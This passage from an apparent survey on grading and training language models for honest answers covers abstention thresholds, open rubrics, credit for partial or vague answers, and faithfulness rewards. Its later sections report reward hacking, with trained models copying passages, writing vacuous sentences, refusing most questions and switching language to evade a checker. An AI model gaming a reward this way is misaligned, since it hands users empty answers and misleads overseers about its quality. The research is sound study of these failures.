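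The revised paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in *Nature* the next year. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that under any right-or-wrong grading, whatever the model believes about the answer, abstaining is strictly worse than the best guess as long as some answer might be marked correct. The proof is a few lines long, and their case depends mainly on how common such grading is. They examined ten influential benchmarks and found that only one, WildBench, might give an abstention any credit. Its ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to responses that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to "fair" ones, even if those contain factual errors or hallucinations.

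These scores matter beyond the tests themselves because developers use them to choose training data, methods and models. Kalai and colleagues argue that adding a few specialized hallucination tests will not be enough if the main ones keep paying for guesses. (Most of the paper's authors work or have worked at OpenAI, whose own models supply its clearest example.)

That example uses SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, many of them obscure, such as in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. OpenAI's 2025 post compares two of the company's models on it. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older o4-mini had higher accuracy, answering 24% correctly, but it answered 75% incorrectly and abstained on 1%.

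A test that scores abstentions at 0 must deduct t/(1 − t) points for each error to set a threshold of t. This is Chow's rule with a = 0, solved for λ. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5, 3 for 0.75 and 9 for 0.9. A penalty of 2, which some restatements give for 0.75, would set the threshold at two thirds. Here are the two models' scores per 100 questions under each penalty, with a model that always abstains for comparison.

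| Error penalty | Answer threshold | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini | Always abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 22 | 24 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −4 | −51 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −56 | −201 | 0 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −212 | −651 | 0 |

The older model, o4-mini, loses its lead once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points, so it is the better choice only for someone who would want an answer with a 4% chance of being right.

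The newer model also does poorly. It gets 54% of its answers wrong, and when the penalty for an error is 1 or more, it scores below a model that always abstains. A model that followed Chow's rule with accurate probabilities would not have a negative expected score, because it would abstain whenever answering would lose points on average. But neither model was told the penalty, so neither could adjust to it.

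### Open rubrics

Kalai and colleagues therefore propose that tests state the penalty in the question, which they call an open rubric. A prompt might say that correct answers earn 1 point and incorrect ones lose 1, so the model should abstain if it is less than 50% likely to be correct. With no penalty, the prompt would tell the model to make its best guess. Exams with negative marking work the same way, since students know the marking scheme and guess accordingly. In their main experiment, they phrased the rubric as credit for abstaining, which they consider easier to understand than a penalty. If abstaining earns 75% credit, for example, the confidence threshold for answering is 75%.

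They reran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with and without a stated rubric. Without one, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of questions correctly and abstained on 63.2%, while o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly. When the stated rubric gave credit only for correct answers, GPT-5-mini abstained on just 1.5% and answered 21.8% correctly, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy without a rubric had therefore come from abstaining.

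Answering another 61.7% of the questions raised the model's accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. If it did about equally well on the other questions in both runs, a rough estimate is that the answers it had withheld were right only 9% of the time, compared with 43% for those it originally gave. Anyone who loses a fifth as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one would have been better off without the withheld answers. By that measure the abstentions were mostly sound, although 9% is an average and there may be some answers the model should have given.

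A larger experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 tested whether open rubrics would encourage developers to adopt a method that reduces errors. In this method, the model answers twice and abstains if it judges the two answers inconsistent. Without a stated rubric, the method lowered accuracy for all four models. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 0.49 to 0.42, but its score with an error penalty of 1 rose from 0.05 to 0.28. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method even though it prevented many errors.

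With the rubric stated, the method improved every model's score at every penalty, including zero. Since abstaining is pointless when errors aren't penalized, the researchers switched at zero to a version that picks the better of two answers. The zero-penalty result therefore shows that a system given the rubric can stop abstaining when abstention earns nothing. It doesn't show that a system can abstain without lowering its score on an accuracy test.

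Stating the penalty also helped without the consistency check. With a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With one exception, models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still overestimated their chances of being right and did not abstain nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the consistency check, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

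### Who should set the price?

Chow's rule determines when to abstain, given the value of abstaining relative to right and wrong answers, but that value has to be chosen separately. Kalai and colleagues note that OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's description of how its models should behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Every threshold between 0 and 1 is consistent with that ranking. Anthropic has used a more specific "net score", with 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, which puts the threshold at 0.5 for every question.

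No single threshold suits every question. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) contrast a wrong expansion of an obscure acronym with a wrong figure for how much weight an elevator can carry. The same question can also have different stakes in different settings. A wrong birthday is often harmless, but it can be dangerous in a hospital, where staff may use it to check that a patient is getting the right treatment. If the harmless error is a tenth as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 0.09. If the hospital error is 19 times as bad as a correct answer is good, the threshold is 0.95. A model that is 60% sure of the date should therefore withhold it in the hospital but give it where an error would be harmless.

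The commercial objection is that people want answers, so they will stop using an assistant that keeps saying "I don't know" and a competitor that guesses will seem more capable. On SimpleQA, the more careful OpenAI model gave no answer to half the questions. If ordinary use looked anything like that, many users would presumably leave and lose both its good answers and its honest abstentions. On this view, developers who reward guessing are responding to what customers want rather than making a mistake about scoring.

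The objection is plausible but unquantified. Kalai and colleagues tested models, not users, so their results don't show how many abstentions people will tolerate. SimpleQA is a poor guide to ordinary use, since few people ask about topics like nineteenth-century vice presidents. A useful experiment would give users assistants with different thresholds and follow those users long enough for them to discover wrong answers. A short trial would be biased towards guessing, because users notice an abstention immediately but may discover an error weeks later or never.

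Chow's framework can account for part of the objection. If abstentions drive users away, a should be lower and the model should answer more often. With λ = 1, moving a from 0 to −0.5 lowers the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25. The dispute is then over whose losses to count. Users bear most of the harm from wrong answers, but the developer loses revenue when they cancel their subscriptions. A developer who sets a by lost revenue alone could choose a very low threshold even for medical questions, where its users would want a high one.

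A better reply is that the penalty for abstaining can vary with the stakes. A model with a low confidence threshold for trivia and a high one for drug doses would abstain mainly where a sensible person would want it to, and so might lose few users. The penalty can also reflect what happens after the abstention. Rejecting a character did little harm in Chow's system if a clerk was there to read it. An assistant that passes hard questions to a human adviser can reasonably abstain more often than one whose users have nowhere else to turn.

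A model must still either be told the stakes or infer them. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so open-rubric tests are in this respect less realistic than ordinary ones. A model might learn to obey a stated penalty and still misjudge the stakes of the hospital question if the user doesn't mention the hospital. The problem is easier for an assistant that answers from a fixed set of documents. The organization that runs it usually knows whether those documents concern drug doses or lottery rules, and can set the threshold in the standing instructions so that users don't have to.

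## What should a partial answer earn?

Chow's rule compares two responses, an answer and an abstention. A model that thinks the standard federal withholding rate on lottery prizes is probably 24%, but possibly 25%, could also name both rates. Researchers studied how to value such answers before today's chatbots existed, because some classifiers return several candidate labels. *Efficient Set-Valued Prediction in Multi-Class Classification* (Mortier, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a short list of diseases can help a doctor a great deal because only those need further investigation.

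### Naming several candidates

The simplest score for a set is discounted accuracy. A set of m candidates earns 1/m if it contains the truth and 0 if it doesn't, so "24% or 25%" earns 0.5 if either rate is right.

*Utility-Based Accuracy Measures to Empirically Evaluate Credal Classifiers* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2011) derives this score by treating the classifier as a gambler. The house takes bets only on single labels and pays 1 for a correct one. A gambler who has narrowed the options to m labels but can't rank them can pick one at random. If the true label is among them, this wins 1/m on average whichever it is, and no other way of betting guarantees as much. A set of m labels that contains the true one therefore scores 1/m.

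Under that scoring rule, a cautious answer earns the same on average as a random guess from within its set. Its expected score is the average of its members' probabilities, so it can never exceed that of the single best guess. Mortier and colleagues describe a case in which ten labels each have a probability of 0.1. Naming all ten earns 0.1 on average, and so does naming any one of them.

*Credal Classification based on AODE and compression coefficients* (Corani and Antonucci, 2012) uses two doctors to show that average scores leave out risk. Both must decide whether patients are healthy or diseased. Doctor Random picks a diagnosis by chance, and Doctor Vacuous always gives both. Each averages 0.5 per patient, but Doctor Vacuous scores exactly 0.5 every time, while Doctor Random scores 1 or 0. If a hospital's income depended on these scores, a manager who disliked risk would prefer Doctor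 Vacuous.

Zaffalon and colleagues represent that preference by raising the credit for sets above 1/m. They suggest that a correct pair should earn between 0.6 and 0.8, and use 0.65 in their experiments. Two versions are now common, each named after what a correct pair earns:

u65 = 1.6/m − 0.6/m²

u80 = 2.2/m − 1.2/m²

Suppose the model gives 24% a probability of 0.6, 25% a probability of 0.3, and one other rate the remaining 0.1. The table shows the expected score of each answer, with the best in each column in bold.

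| Answer | Chance of containing the truth | Discounted accuracy | u65 | u80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 0.6 | **0.60** | **0.60** | 0.60 |
| 24% or 25% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.585 | **0.72** |
| All three rates | 1 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.60 |

The model's beliefs are the same in every column, so only the credit rule determines whether it should mention 25%. If a pair containing the correct answer earns v, naming both is better when 0.9v is greater than 0.6, which means v must exceed two thirds. The F1 score, which some researchers use here, gives such a pair two thirds, so the two answers would tie. In general, the second candidate is worth adding when its probability divided by the first's exceeds (1 − v)/v, which is 0.54 under u65 and 0.25 under u80.

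Zaffalon and colleagues found the same sensitivity in real data when they compared an ordinary classifier with a cautious one on a standard two-label data set. When the cautious classifier named both labels, the ordinary one was right 59% to 65% of the time, depending on the amount of training data. The cautious classifier therefore scored slightly higher overall with a credit of 0.65 for naming both labels, but would have scored slightly lower with a credit of 0.6.

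### Who decides the credit for a pair?

Researchers broadly agree on what a credit function should look like. Mortier and colleagues list four conditions: a correct single answer earns 1, larger sets earn less, every set earns more than 1/m, and the curve's shape makes the best set easy to find. With such a curve, a program can add candidates in order of probability and stop as soon as the expected score falls. *Compact set-valued deep ensembling in multi-class classification* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) adds that raising the credit for sets should never remove a candidate that was already in the best answer. Both u65 and u80 meet all these conditions, as does every other curve in the same family that gives a correct pair between 0.5 and 1.

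The theory doesn't narrow that range further. *Evaluating credal classifiers by utility-discounted predictive accuracy* (Zaffalon, Corani and Mauá, 2012) describes its measure as having an objective part and a part that depends on how much the decision-maker dislikes risk, and the second part has to be measured.

Lopes de Souza, Destercke and Imoussaten (2026), in *How Much Imprecision is Enough Imprecision in my Classifier?*, propose to learn how much a partial answer should earn by showing users examples. Suppose one classifier always names a single label and is right 80% of the time. A more cautious one gives the correct single label 65% of the time and a pair containing the correct label another 20%. If a correct single label earns 1, the two classifiers are equally good when a correct pair earns 0.75, since 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.8. A user who prefers the cautious classifier must value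 a correct pair at more than 0.75, so the next comparison tests 0.875, and each further choice halves the remaining range.

In tests on six data sets with a simulated user who valued a pair at 0.6, each comparison needed between 4 and 12 examples. A person could look through that many, but the researchers have not yet tried the procedure on real people, whose preferences may not fit the formula. They point out that a user might prefer "car, truck or bus" to "car or cat" when the truth is a car, even though the second set is smaller. A user might also mind a wrong answer less if it named several candidates, because the length of the list was a warning.

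Risk aversion also does little to justify the extra credit when scores are averaged over many questions. Zaffalon and colleagues contrast a patient, who cares about one diagnosis, with an online trader, who cares about the day's total. Over many bets, luck evens out and Doctor Vacuous's advantage over Doctor Random shrinks towards zero. A developer who averages scores over thousands of questions is in the trader's position, so has little such reason to award more than 1/m. For written answers, a better reason is that "24% or 25%" shows the reader what to check, while a guess at one of the two figures looks equally confident whether it is right or wrong.

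### Less specific answers

A vague statement is also a set of candidates, as "born in the 1880s" covers ten possible years. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) formalizes this by pairing each statement with the set of all statements that imply it. A less specific statement has a larger set, which is more likely to include the truth.

In principle, then, u65 or u80 could score vague answers too, but the number of candidates an answer covers depends on the unit. Under u80, "the 1880s" earns about 0.2 if the candidates are years and less than 0.001 if they are days. For an answer like "an Indian poet", nobody knows how many candidates there are.

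Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, avoid counting by ranking the correct answers to each question from most to least specific. They call this GRANOLA QA, and their data set, GRANOLA-EQ, has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the correct answers are "Westcliff-on-Sea", "Essex" or "England". Accuracy is 1 if a response matches any of them. A separate informativeness score is exp(−k(i − 1)) for a match at level i, where k sets how fast credit falls. A wrong answer or "I don't know" scores 0 for informativeness.

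Errors and abstentions both score 0 for informativeness, so that score alone would reward guessing. A training reward would also need to subtract a penalty λ for errors. Suppose the right answer is 1884, k is 0.5, and the model is 50% sure of the year, 90% sure of the decade and certain of the century. The expected scores are as follows.

| Answer | Credit if right | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
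| 1884 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −1 |
| The 1880s | 0.61 | **0.55** | **0.45** | 0.25 |
| The nineteenth century | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.37 | **0.37** |
| "I don't know" | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Raising the error penalty λ makes a vaguer answer the best choice, whereas under Chow's rule it could only turn an answer into an abstention. A vague answer with credit v beats an abstention that earns 0 when its probability of being right exceeds λ/(v + λ). With λ = 1, this threshold is 0.62 for the decade and 0.73 for the century, because the vaguer answer earns less credit.

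Language models often have knowledge of this kind. When Yona and colleagues asked ChatGPT for the birthday of the economist Mark Bils, it gave three different dates, all in the correct year, 1958. Their method, DRAG, samples several answers and has a model state what they have in common. With Google's PaLM 2-M, ordinary answers were wrong 50% of the time. Letting the model say "I don't know" reduced this to between 35% and 37%, and so did DRAG. But the model abstained on 20% of questions when it could say "I don't know" and gave a correct vague answer on 5%, while with DRAG it abstained on 7% and gave a correct vague answer on 20%. DRAG therefore mostly replaced abstentions with answers a reader could use.

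A reward based on similarity to a reference answer would miss this improvement. Yona and colleagues tried BLEURT, a model that scores how close two texts are in meaning. Correct but vague answers averaged 0.28, wrong answers 0.26, and fully specific correct answers 0.83.

### Removing claims until a guarantee holds

Mohri and Hashimoto take another approach to long answers. The developer chooses how often an answer may contain an error, and an algorithm removes doubtful claims until the answers meet that limit. The method sets no penalty for a missing claim.

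The method starts by having GPT-4 answer a question and split its answer into claims. GPT-4 then answers the same question five more times, and each claim's confidence score is the number of new answers that contain it. Next, for each of a set of calibration questions whose claims people have checked, the algorithm finds the lowest cut-off score that removes every false claim. Finally, it sorts these cut-offs and picks one high enough for the chosen share of questions. With 49 calibration questions and a permitted error rate of 20%, it picks the 40th lowest.

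This is conformal prediction, a general technique for turning uncertain scores into guarantees. If new questions come from the same source as the calibration questions, a filtered answer will be free of errors at least 80% of the time. The guarantee holds however bad the confidence scores are, but the worse they are, the more of the answers the algorithm has to delete.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 questions from each of three data sets, and they themselves labelled the claims. On short biographies, fewer than a third of GPT-4's original answers were free of errors. Filtering out around half the claims raised that share to about 80%. On real Google queries, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points. In mathematics, a similar gain required removing only about 10%.

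The guarantee covers only correctness. An empty answer counts as correct by definition, and Mohri and Hashimoto warn that the cut-off may be so high that answers become uninformative or empty. If the guaranteed condition were used as a reward, it would be the all-or-nothing score that favours silence. The condition works better as a filter, because the algorithm looks for the lowest cut-off that meets the limit and so keeps as much of the answer as the confidence scores allow.

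Their examples also show that deletion can change what an answer means. When asked about John Estes, GPT-4 listed several people with that name and said it could not tell which one the user meant. The filtered answer describes only Sleepy John Estes, a blues musician. Every remaining claim is true, but a reader who wanted a different John Estes no longer learns that there are others. In a mathematics example, the filter removed a wrong total and kept correct steps towards it, so the response is true but doesn't answer the question. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses a related problem by requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual.

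### Answering some parts of a question

When a question has separate parts, a model can decide separately whether to answer each one. Nguyen and Hüllermeier worked out the theory in *Reliable Multilabel Classification* (2020), for classifiers that decide whether each of several labels applies to an item. Their classifier may abstain on some labels and predict the rest. It receives a penalty for each wrong prediction, plus another that depends on how many labels it skipped.

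If every skipped label receives the same penalty, this amounts to applying Chow's rule to each label. Suppose the student asks an admissions assistant about a foreign degree, an English score and a grade average, and the assistant's chances of being right are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.55. If a right part earns 1 point and a wrong part loses 3, answering the first two parts and abstaining on the third scores 1.4 on average. Answering all three scores 0.6, and abstaining on everything scores 0. A single verdict on the whole response would separate these options less clearly, because it would have to count the two-part answer as either a success or a failure.

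The penalty need not be the same for every skipped part. If a user can manage without one part but not without three, the third abstention can carry a larger penalty than the first. This removes one limitation of Chow's rule, at least within a single response.

Many evaluations use a coarser scale. In CRAG, a question-answering benchmark that Yang and colleagues at Meta published in 2024, human graders sort responses into four grades. A perfect response earns 1, an acceptable one 0.5, a missing one (such as "I don't know") 0, and an incorrect one −1. If a model is sure it can give an acceptable response, and a failed attempt at a perfect one would be incorrect, it should try for the perfect one only when its chance of success is above 75%.

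CRAG gives half marks to "acceptable" responses, meaning useful ones with minor errors. That definition fits a response with one small invention but not a faithful response that covers half the question. Reusing the scale in a faithfulness reward would therefore give half marks for the kind of invention the reward is supposed to discourage. CRAG's automatic version also merges the perfect and acceptable grades, so there is no half mark when a model does the grading.

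### Does credit for vagueness invite empty answers?

If "the nineteenth century" earns 0.37, the next less specific answer, "at some point in the past", might earn 0.22. It can't be wrong, so it earns 0.22 however large the penalty for errors, and it always earns more than an "I don't know" that earns 0. The problem is worse for yes-or-no questions scored with u80. A model that answers "yes or no" to every question earns 0.8 each time, more than a model that picks one answer and is right 79% of the time.

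A confident model gains nothing from a vague answer. If it is sure of 1884, giving that year earns 1 and anything vaguer earns less. But when the model is unsure, an empty answer could earn more than a guess, an abstention or a partly informative answer. An empty answer should therefore earn the same as an abstention, since it gives the reader just as little information about the question. Mortier and colleagues propose a family of credit functions that give the abstention reward to a set containing every possible label, and progressively more to smaller sets. But an open question has no list of possible labels, so a developer needs another way to recognise an empty answer.

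One way is to check whether the question alone implies the answer. Yona and colleagues call an answer trivial if someone could give it after seeing the question with the name blanked out. "Earth" is a trivial answer to "Where was [X] born?" They applied this test by hand to 124 questions sampled from their own data set, and 6% failed. For a question about which music label represents the singer Sarah Buxton, for instance, the accepted answers included "a music label". A developer could have a model run the same check during training. "At some point in the past" would then earn nothing, but "in Europe" would pass and could still earn too much.

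Credit based on information gives a finer scale. Let q be the probability that someone who has seen only the question would assign to a statement. The statement then carries log₂(1/q) bits of information, and its credit can be that number divided by the bits in the full answer. For example, if all 200 years from 1801 to 2000 seem equally likely beforehand, a full answer that gives the exact year carries log₂(200), or about 7.6 bits.

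| Answer | Probability beforehand (q) | Bits | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1884 | 1/200 | 7.6 | 1 |
| The 1880s | 1/20 | 4.3 | 0.57 |
| The nineteenth century | 1/2 | 1 | 0.13 |
| At some point in the past | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Credit now falls to zero by itself, and counting days instead of years would not change q. The scale also helps with a problem Yona and colleagues acknowledge, that vague answers are easier to guess. A model might say that someone with a Russian-sounding name was born in Russia while knowing nothing else about them. If people who saw only the name would give Russia a probability of 0.8, the answer carries just 0.3 bits.

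Finding q is difficult because in practice it would have to come from another language model, whose probabilities may be poor. An answer can also be informative without being useful. "Between 400 and 2,000 kilograms" may carry several bits about an elevator's load limit but not help someone decide whether it can carry a 900-kilogram piano.

A developer can also require the response to state what it left out, as in "He was born in the 1880s, but the sources do not give the year." A similar note would have made the filtered answer about John Estes much less misleading. When a model answers from supplied passages, this requirement also makes evasion easier to catch. Suppose a passage gives the year as 1884. "The 1880s" alone would be true and supported, but a checker could use the passage to show that "the sources do not give the year" is false. A model answering from memory can only report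 that it is unsure of the year, which no passage can confirm or refute.

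## Do models trained for supported sentences copy, shorten or refuse?

In the lottery example, a faithfulness reward scores a copied passage and a one-sentence answer as highly as the full answer. A model trained on that reward might still write full answers. Pham and colleagues tested this most directly, by training models to raise the share of supported sentences and measuring how the answers changed. The models copied passages, shortened their answers, wrote empty sentences or declined to answer, and which of these they did depended largely on which of the others the training discouraged.

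### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

Pham and colleagues count a word as copied if it lies in a run of at least five words that also appears in the passages. They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are copied, and authored otherwise. The last sentence of the full lottery answer shares the run "25% or 33% for federal tax" with passage 2. The run makes up 6 of the sentence's 23 words, about 26%, so the sentence counts as authored.

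A sentence is vacuous if the checker accepts it when given the question but no passages. For example, if the question is about a song, "The song was released" is vacuous. An authored sentence is grounded if it isn't vacuous and the passages support it. Only grounded sentences show that a model can write reliably from its sources.

Suppose a share ρ of an answer's sentences are copied. Let s_c be the fraction of those that the checker supports, and s_a the same fraction for the authored ones. The faithfulness reward is then

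R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

In an answer with n sentences, replacing an authored sentence with a copied one raises ρ by 1/n. If the support rates for copied and authored sentences, s_c and s_a, stay the same, this changes R by (s_c − s_a)/n. Copying therefore raises R whenever the checker supports copied sentences more often than authored ones.

The researchers sampled answers from untrained models on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that need long answers. The checker rejected 15.3% of the sentences that Qwen3.5-9B had written itself and 4.2% of those it had copied. Replacing one self-written sentence with a copied one in a four-sentence answer would therefore add about 0.03 to the reward on average. GRPO rescales rewards, so even a small difference can steer training if it is consistent.

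In RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which human annotators marked the errors, 12.2% of authored sentences contained an error, against 1.9% of copied ones. This suggests that the gap that checkers find between the two is not just a bias towards familiar wording, although checkers do accept authored sentences more often the closer these are to a passage.

The formula also implies that the incentive to copy is strongest where a model's own sentences are least reliable. If they were all as well supported as copied ones, copying would gain nothing. On ELI5, which has open-ended questions and often unhelpful passages, the rejection rates for Qwen3.5-9B were 23.9% for its own sentences and 3.0% for copied ones.

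### What the trained models did

The table shows Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA before and after training. Exact match is the percentage of the expected short answers that appear in a response. The copy penalty is proportional to the share of copied words, and the run that used it also used the KL penalty.

| Training | Reward | Copied words | Words per answer | Vacuous sentences | Answers that decline | Exact match |
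|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 38.8% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5 |
| Plain GRPO | 98.9 | 72.8% | 14 | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 39.2% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8 |
| GRPO with copy penalty | 92.0 | 11.8% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2 |
| DPO | 94.6 | 53.4% | 56 | 16.9% | 1.7% | 41.8 |

Plain GRPO brought the reward close to its maximum, but 81% of the answers contained no sentence the model had written itself. With the KL penalty, copying stayed at its old level, but refusals more than doubled. The copy penalty cut copying by more than two thirds, but the model then declined most questions.

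In the copy-penalty run, the checker seems to have scored most refusals as supported. If 64.5% of answers are refusals and the average reward is 92.0, the refusals must average at least 0.88 even if every other answer scores 1 (assuming all answers count equally). Copied sentences score higher, at about 0.96. This would explain why refusals vanished under plain GRPO and returned once copying was penalized. The KL penalty probably does little to prevent refusals, because the starting model already declines some questions.

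Under plain GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B hardly copied and instead learned to write about eight words per answer, most often "A film was made" or "A song was released". It earned a reward of 99.8 but an exact match of only 0.5. With the KL penalty, the two Llama models in the study copied more on average, while the two Qwen models declined to answer more often.

Choosing training pairs carefully didn't stop copying from increasing either. In one DPO run, the preferred answer in each pair was better supported than the other, but the two had nearly equal copy shares. The model's copy share still rose from 38.8% to 44.9%.

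The experiments tried only one strength for each penalty. Pham and colleagues argue that no KL strength would solve the problem, because the best policy always shifts towards whatever raises R, and a stronger penalty reduces both the improvement and the use of the shortcut. They are right about the direction of the shift, but a developer might accept a small one, and nobody has measured how the trade-off changes with penalty strength on this task.

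### Similar results with other rewards

In *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026) describe a longer series of shortcuts. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to search medical literature and answer health questions. Their reward multiplied a correctness score by a factor that rose with supported claims and fell with contradicted ones. When GPT-4o-mini checked the claims, the average answer shrank from 394 to 130 characters, because shorter answers make fewer claims that the evidence can contradict.

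A penalty on very short answers brought the length back up to 216 characters, but then the model answered 98% of questions without searching. A bonus for searching fixed that, but the answers shrank again, to 141 characters. Later the model switched to Chinese, which let it evade a checker prompted in English. This continued until the instructions required English.

Ji and colleagues attribute the chain to the strength of the checker's signal. A local classifier that marked 54% of claims as supported, against 86% for GPT-4o-mini, did not cause it. But they ran each configuration only once, and on another model the same classifier marked 85% of claims as supported without causing the chain, so strength alone can't be the explanation. The sequence of fixes is better evidence than their theory about it, and it shows the same rerouting on a different task, with a reward that also gave credit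 for correct answers.

Models can learn to copy even when the reward doesn't measure support. In early runs for *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025) rewarded models only for matching a short reference answer. The models tended to copy spans from the passage and lost the ability to write long responses, though the paper gives no figures for these runs.

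Their remedy makes the model write a long answer followed by a short one. The model then answers the question again, using its own long answer in place of the passage. The long answer earns a point if the model still finds the correct short answer. A refusal or an uninformative sentence would normally fail this test, but a copied sentence that contains the answer would pass, and so would a long answer with invented details around the correct fact. The method therefore protects against saying too little, but it requires a correct short answer for every training question.

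### Earlier evidence from summaries

Summarization researchers had encountered the copying problem years earlier. Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into quarters by how many of the headline's words came from the article. They trained one model on each quarter and did nothing else to improve faithfulness. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the source, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 72% of the time. The model that copied most took 87% of its words from the source, and annotators judged its headlines faithful 89% of the time.

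Plotted together, the four models form a curve that shows how much a model can raise faithfulness just by copying more. A new method is an improvement only if it is more faithful than this curve at the same level of copying. Ladhak and colleagues found that two published methods that had raised faithfulness did not consistently beat the curve. A program that picked the least copied headline among those a checker judged faithful did beat it, so faithfulness can improve without more copying. Its headlines took 65% of their words from the source and were 84% faithful, compared with 76% and 83% for an ordinary model.

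Later work is consistent with this. In *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2021), Dreyer, Liu and colleagues collected 10,200 human judgments and proposed factuality scores that adjust for copying. In *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization* (2023), a method that looks ahead while generating text raised faithfulness by 30% and reduced rewording by only 7%. Checkers have still scored extracts higher, though. The experiments in *GenerationPrograms* (2025) used MiniCheck, the family of checkers behind the reward of Pham and colleagues, and found that extracted summaries scored highest on faithfulness, while freely written ones were closest to the reference answers.

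Reinforcement learning on such a score can also improve support without causing much copying. *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to write one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, rewarding summaries that follow from the article. The share that passed an automatic check for this rose from 64% to 95%. Average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words, and the summaries took slightly more of their vocabulary from the article, but they still rarely copied long runs of text.

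Human raters judged 57% of the new summaries fully supported, compared with 27% before, so the automatic check had passed far too many summaries. The raters also found the new summaries more concise and better at conveying what mattered. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary's verdict changed during training, nearly always from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place or a cause. In another 13, it had made a detail vaguer, such as by saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

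These partial answers were improvements, probably because the starting model produced a lot of unsupported content. It had learned from BBC opening sentences, and raters found only 24% of those fully supported by the rest of the article. Qwen3.5-9B's answers on ASQA already scored 87.1, so further cuts would more often remove good material. Among the summarization models, the one with 220 million parameters halved the length of its summaries, while two larger ones barely changed theirs. A weaker KL penalty also led to shorter summaries.

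### Is copying a fault?

In *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2025) deliberately trained models to copy more. They found that, of six models with answers in RAGTruth, those that copied most produced the fewest hallucinations. They then used DPO to make models prefer answers built from source sentences. They argue that a quotation carries its own evidence, which matters when a patient or doctor can't judge whether a paraphrase is accurate.

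With only 365 training examples, Long and colleagues' models beat the best competing method by 12 to 25 percentage points on FaithEval, a test whose passages contradict common knowledge. The test measures whether a model follows the passage rather than its memory, but not whether a long answer is useful. The training also taught more than copying, because the researchers filtered candidate answers for relevance and fluency and, where the correct answer was known, attached it to the preferred response and wrong answers to the others.

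The two camps agree that copied sentences are usually supported, but disagree about whether a model deserves credit for them. The answer depends on what the reader needs. Someone checking the wording of a law may want a quotation, and Pham and colleagues accept that a plain faithfulness reward suits such uses. But a copied sentence can be accurate and still irrelevant. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) found that the better a commercial AI search engine's citations supported its statements, the less useful it tended to seem to users (r = −0.96). Bing Chat had the best-supported statements and the lowest usefulness rating, partly because it copied irrelevant text. The correlation is based on only four engines, which differed in many other ways.

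A reward can make copying useful if it selects for relevance, as the filters used by Long and colleagues do. The plain faithfulness reward does not, so it scores an irrelevant quotation as highly as a relevant one.

### How Authored-Sentence Credit works

Pham and colleagues propose a different reward, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), which pays only for grounded sentences. It applies three tests to every sentence in a sampled answer:

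- If at least half of the sentence's words are copied, it earns 0.
- If the checker accepts the sentence from the question alone, it earns 0.
- Otherwise the checker estimates the probability p that the passages support the sentence. If p is 0.5 or less, the sentence earns 0. Above that, it earns 1 − ln p / ln 0.5.

This last formula gives 0.26 when p is 0.6, 0.85 when p is 0.9, and 1 when p is 1. A sentence that barely passes therefore earns much less than a clearly supported one.

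The method also changes what GRPO compares. On samples from the untrained models, GRPO's single advantage per answer barely separated good sentences from copied ones. Among the sentences whose probability GRPO would change, it would have reinforced 75.5% of the grounded ones, 72.0% of the copied ones and 58.8% of the vacuous ones. ASC instead pools the sentences of all the answers to a question, and each sentence's advantage is

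advantage = (sentence's credit − mean credit in the pool) / (standard deviation of the credits)

The first four lottery responses contain nine sentences. If the checker is certain about every supported sentence, seven earn a credit of 1, while the copied passage and the 37% sentence earn 0. The mean credit is then 0.78 and the standard deviation is 0.42.

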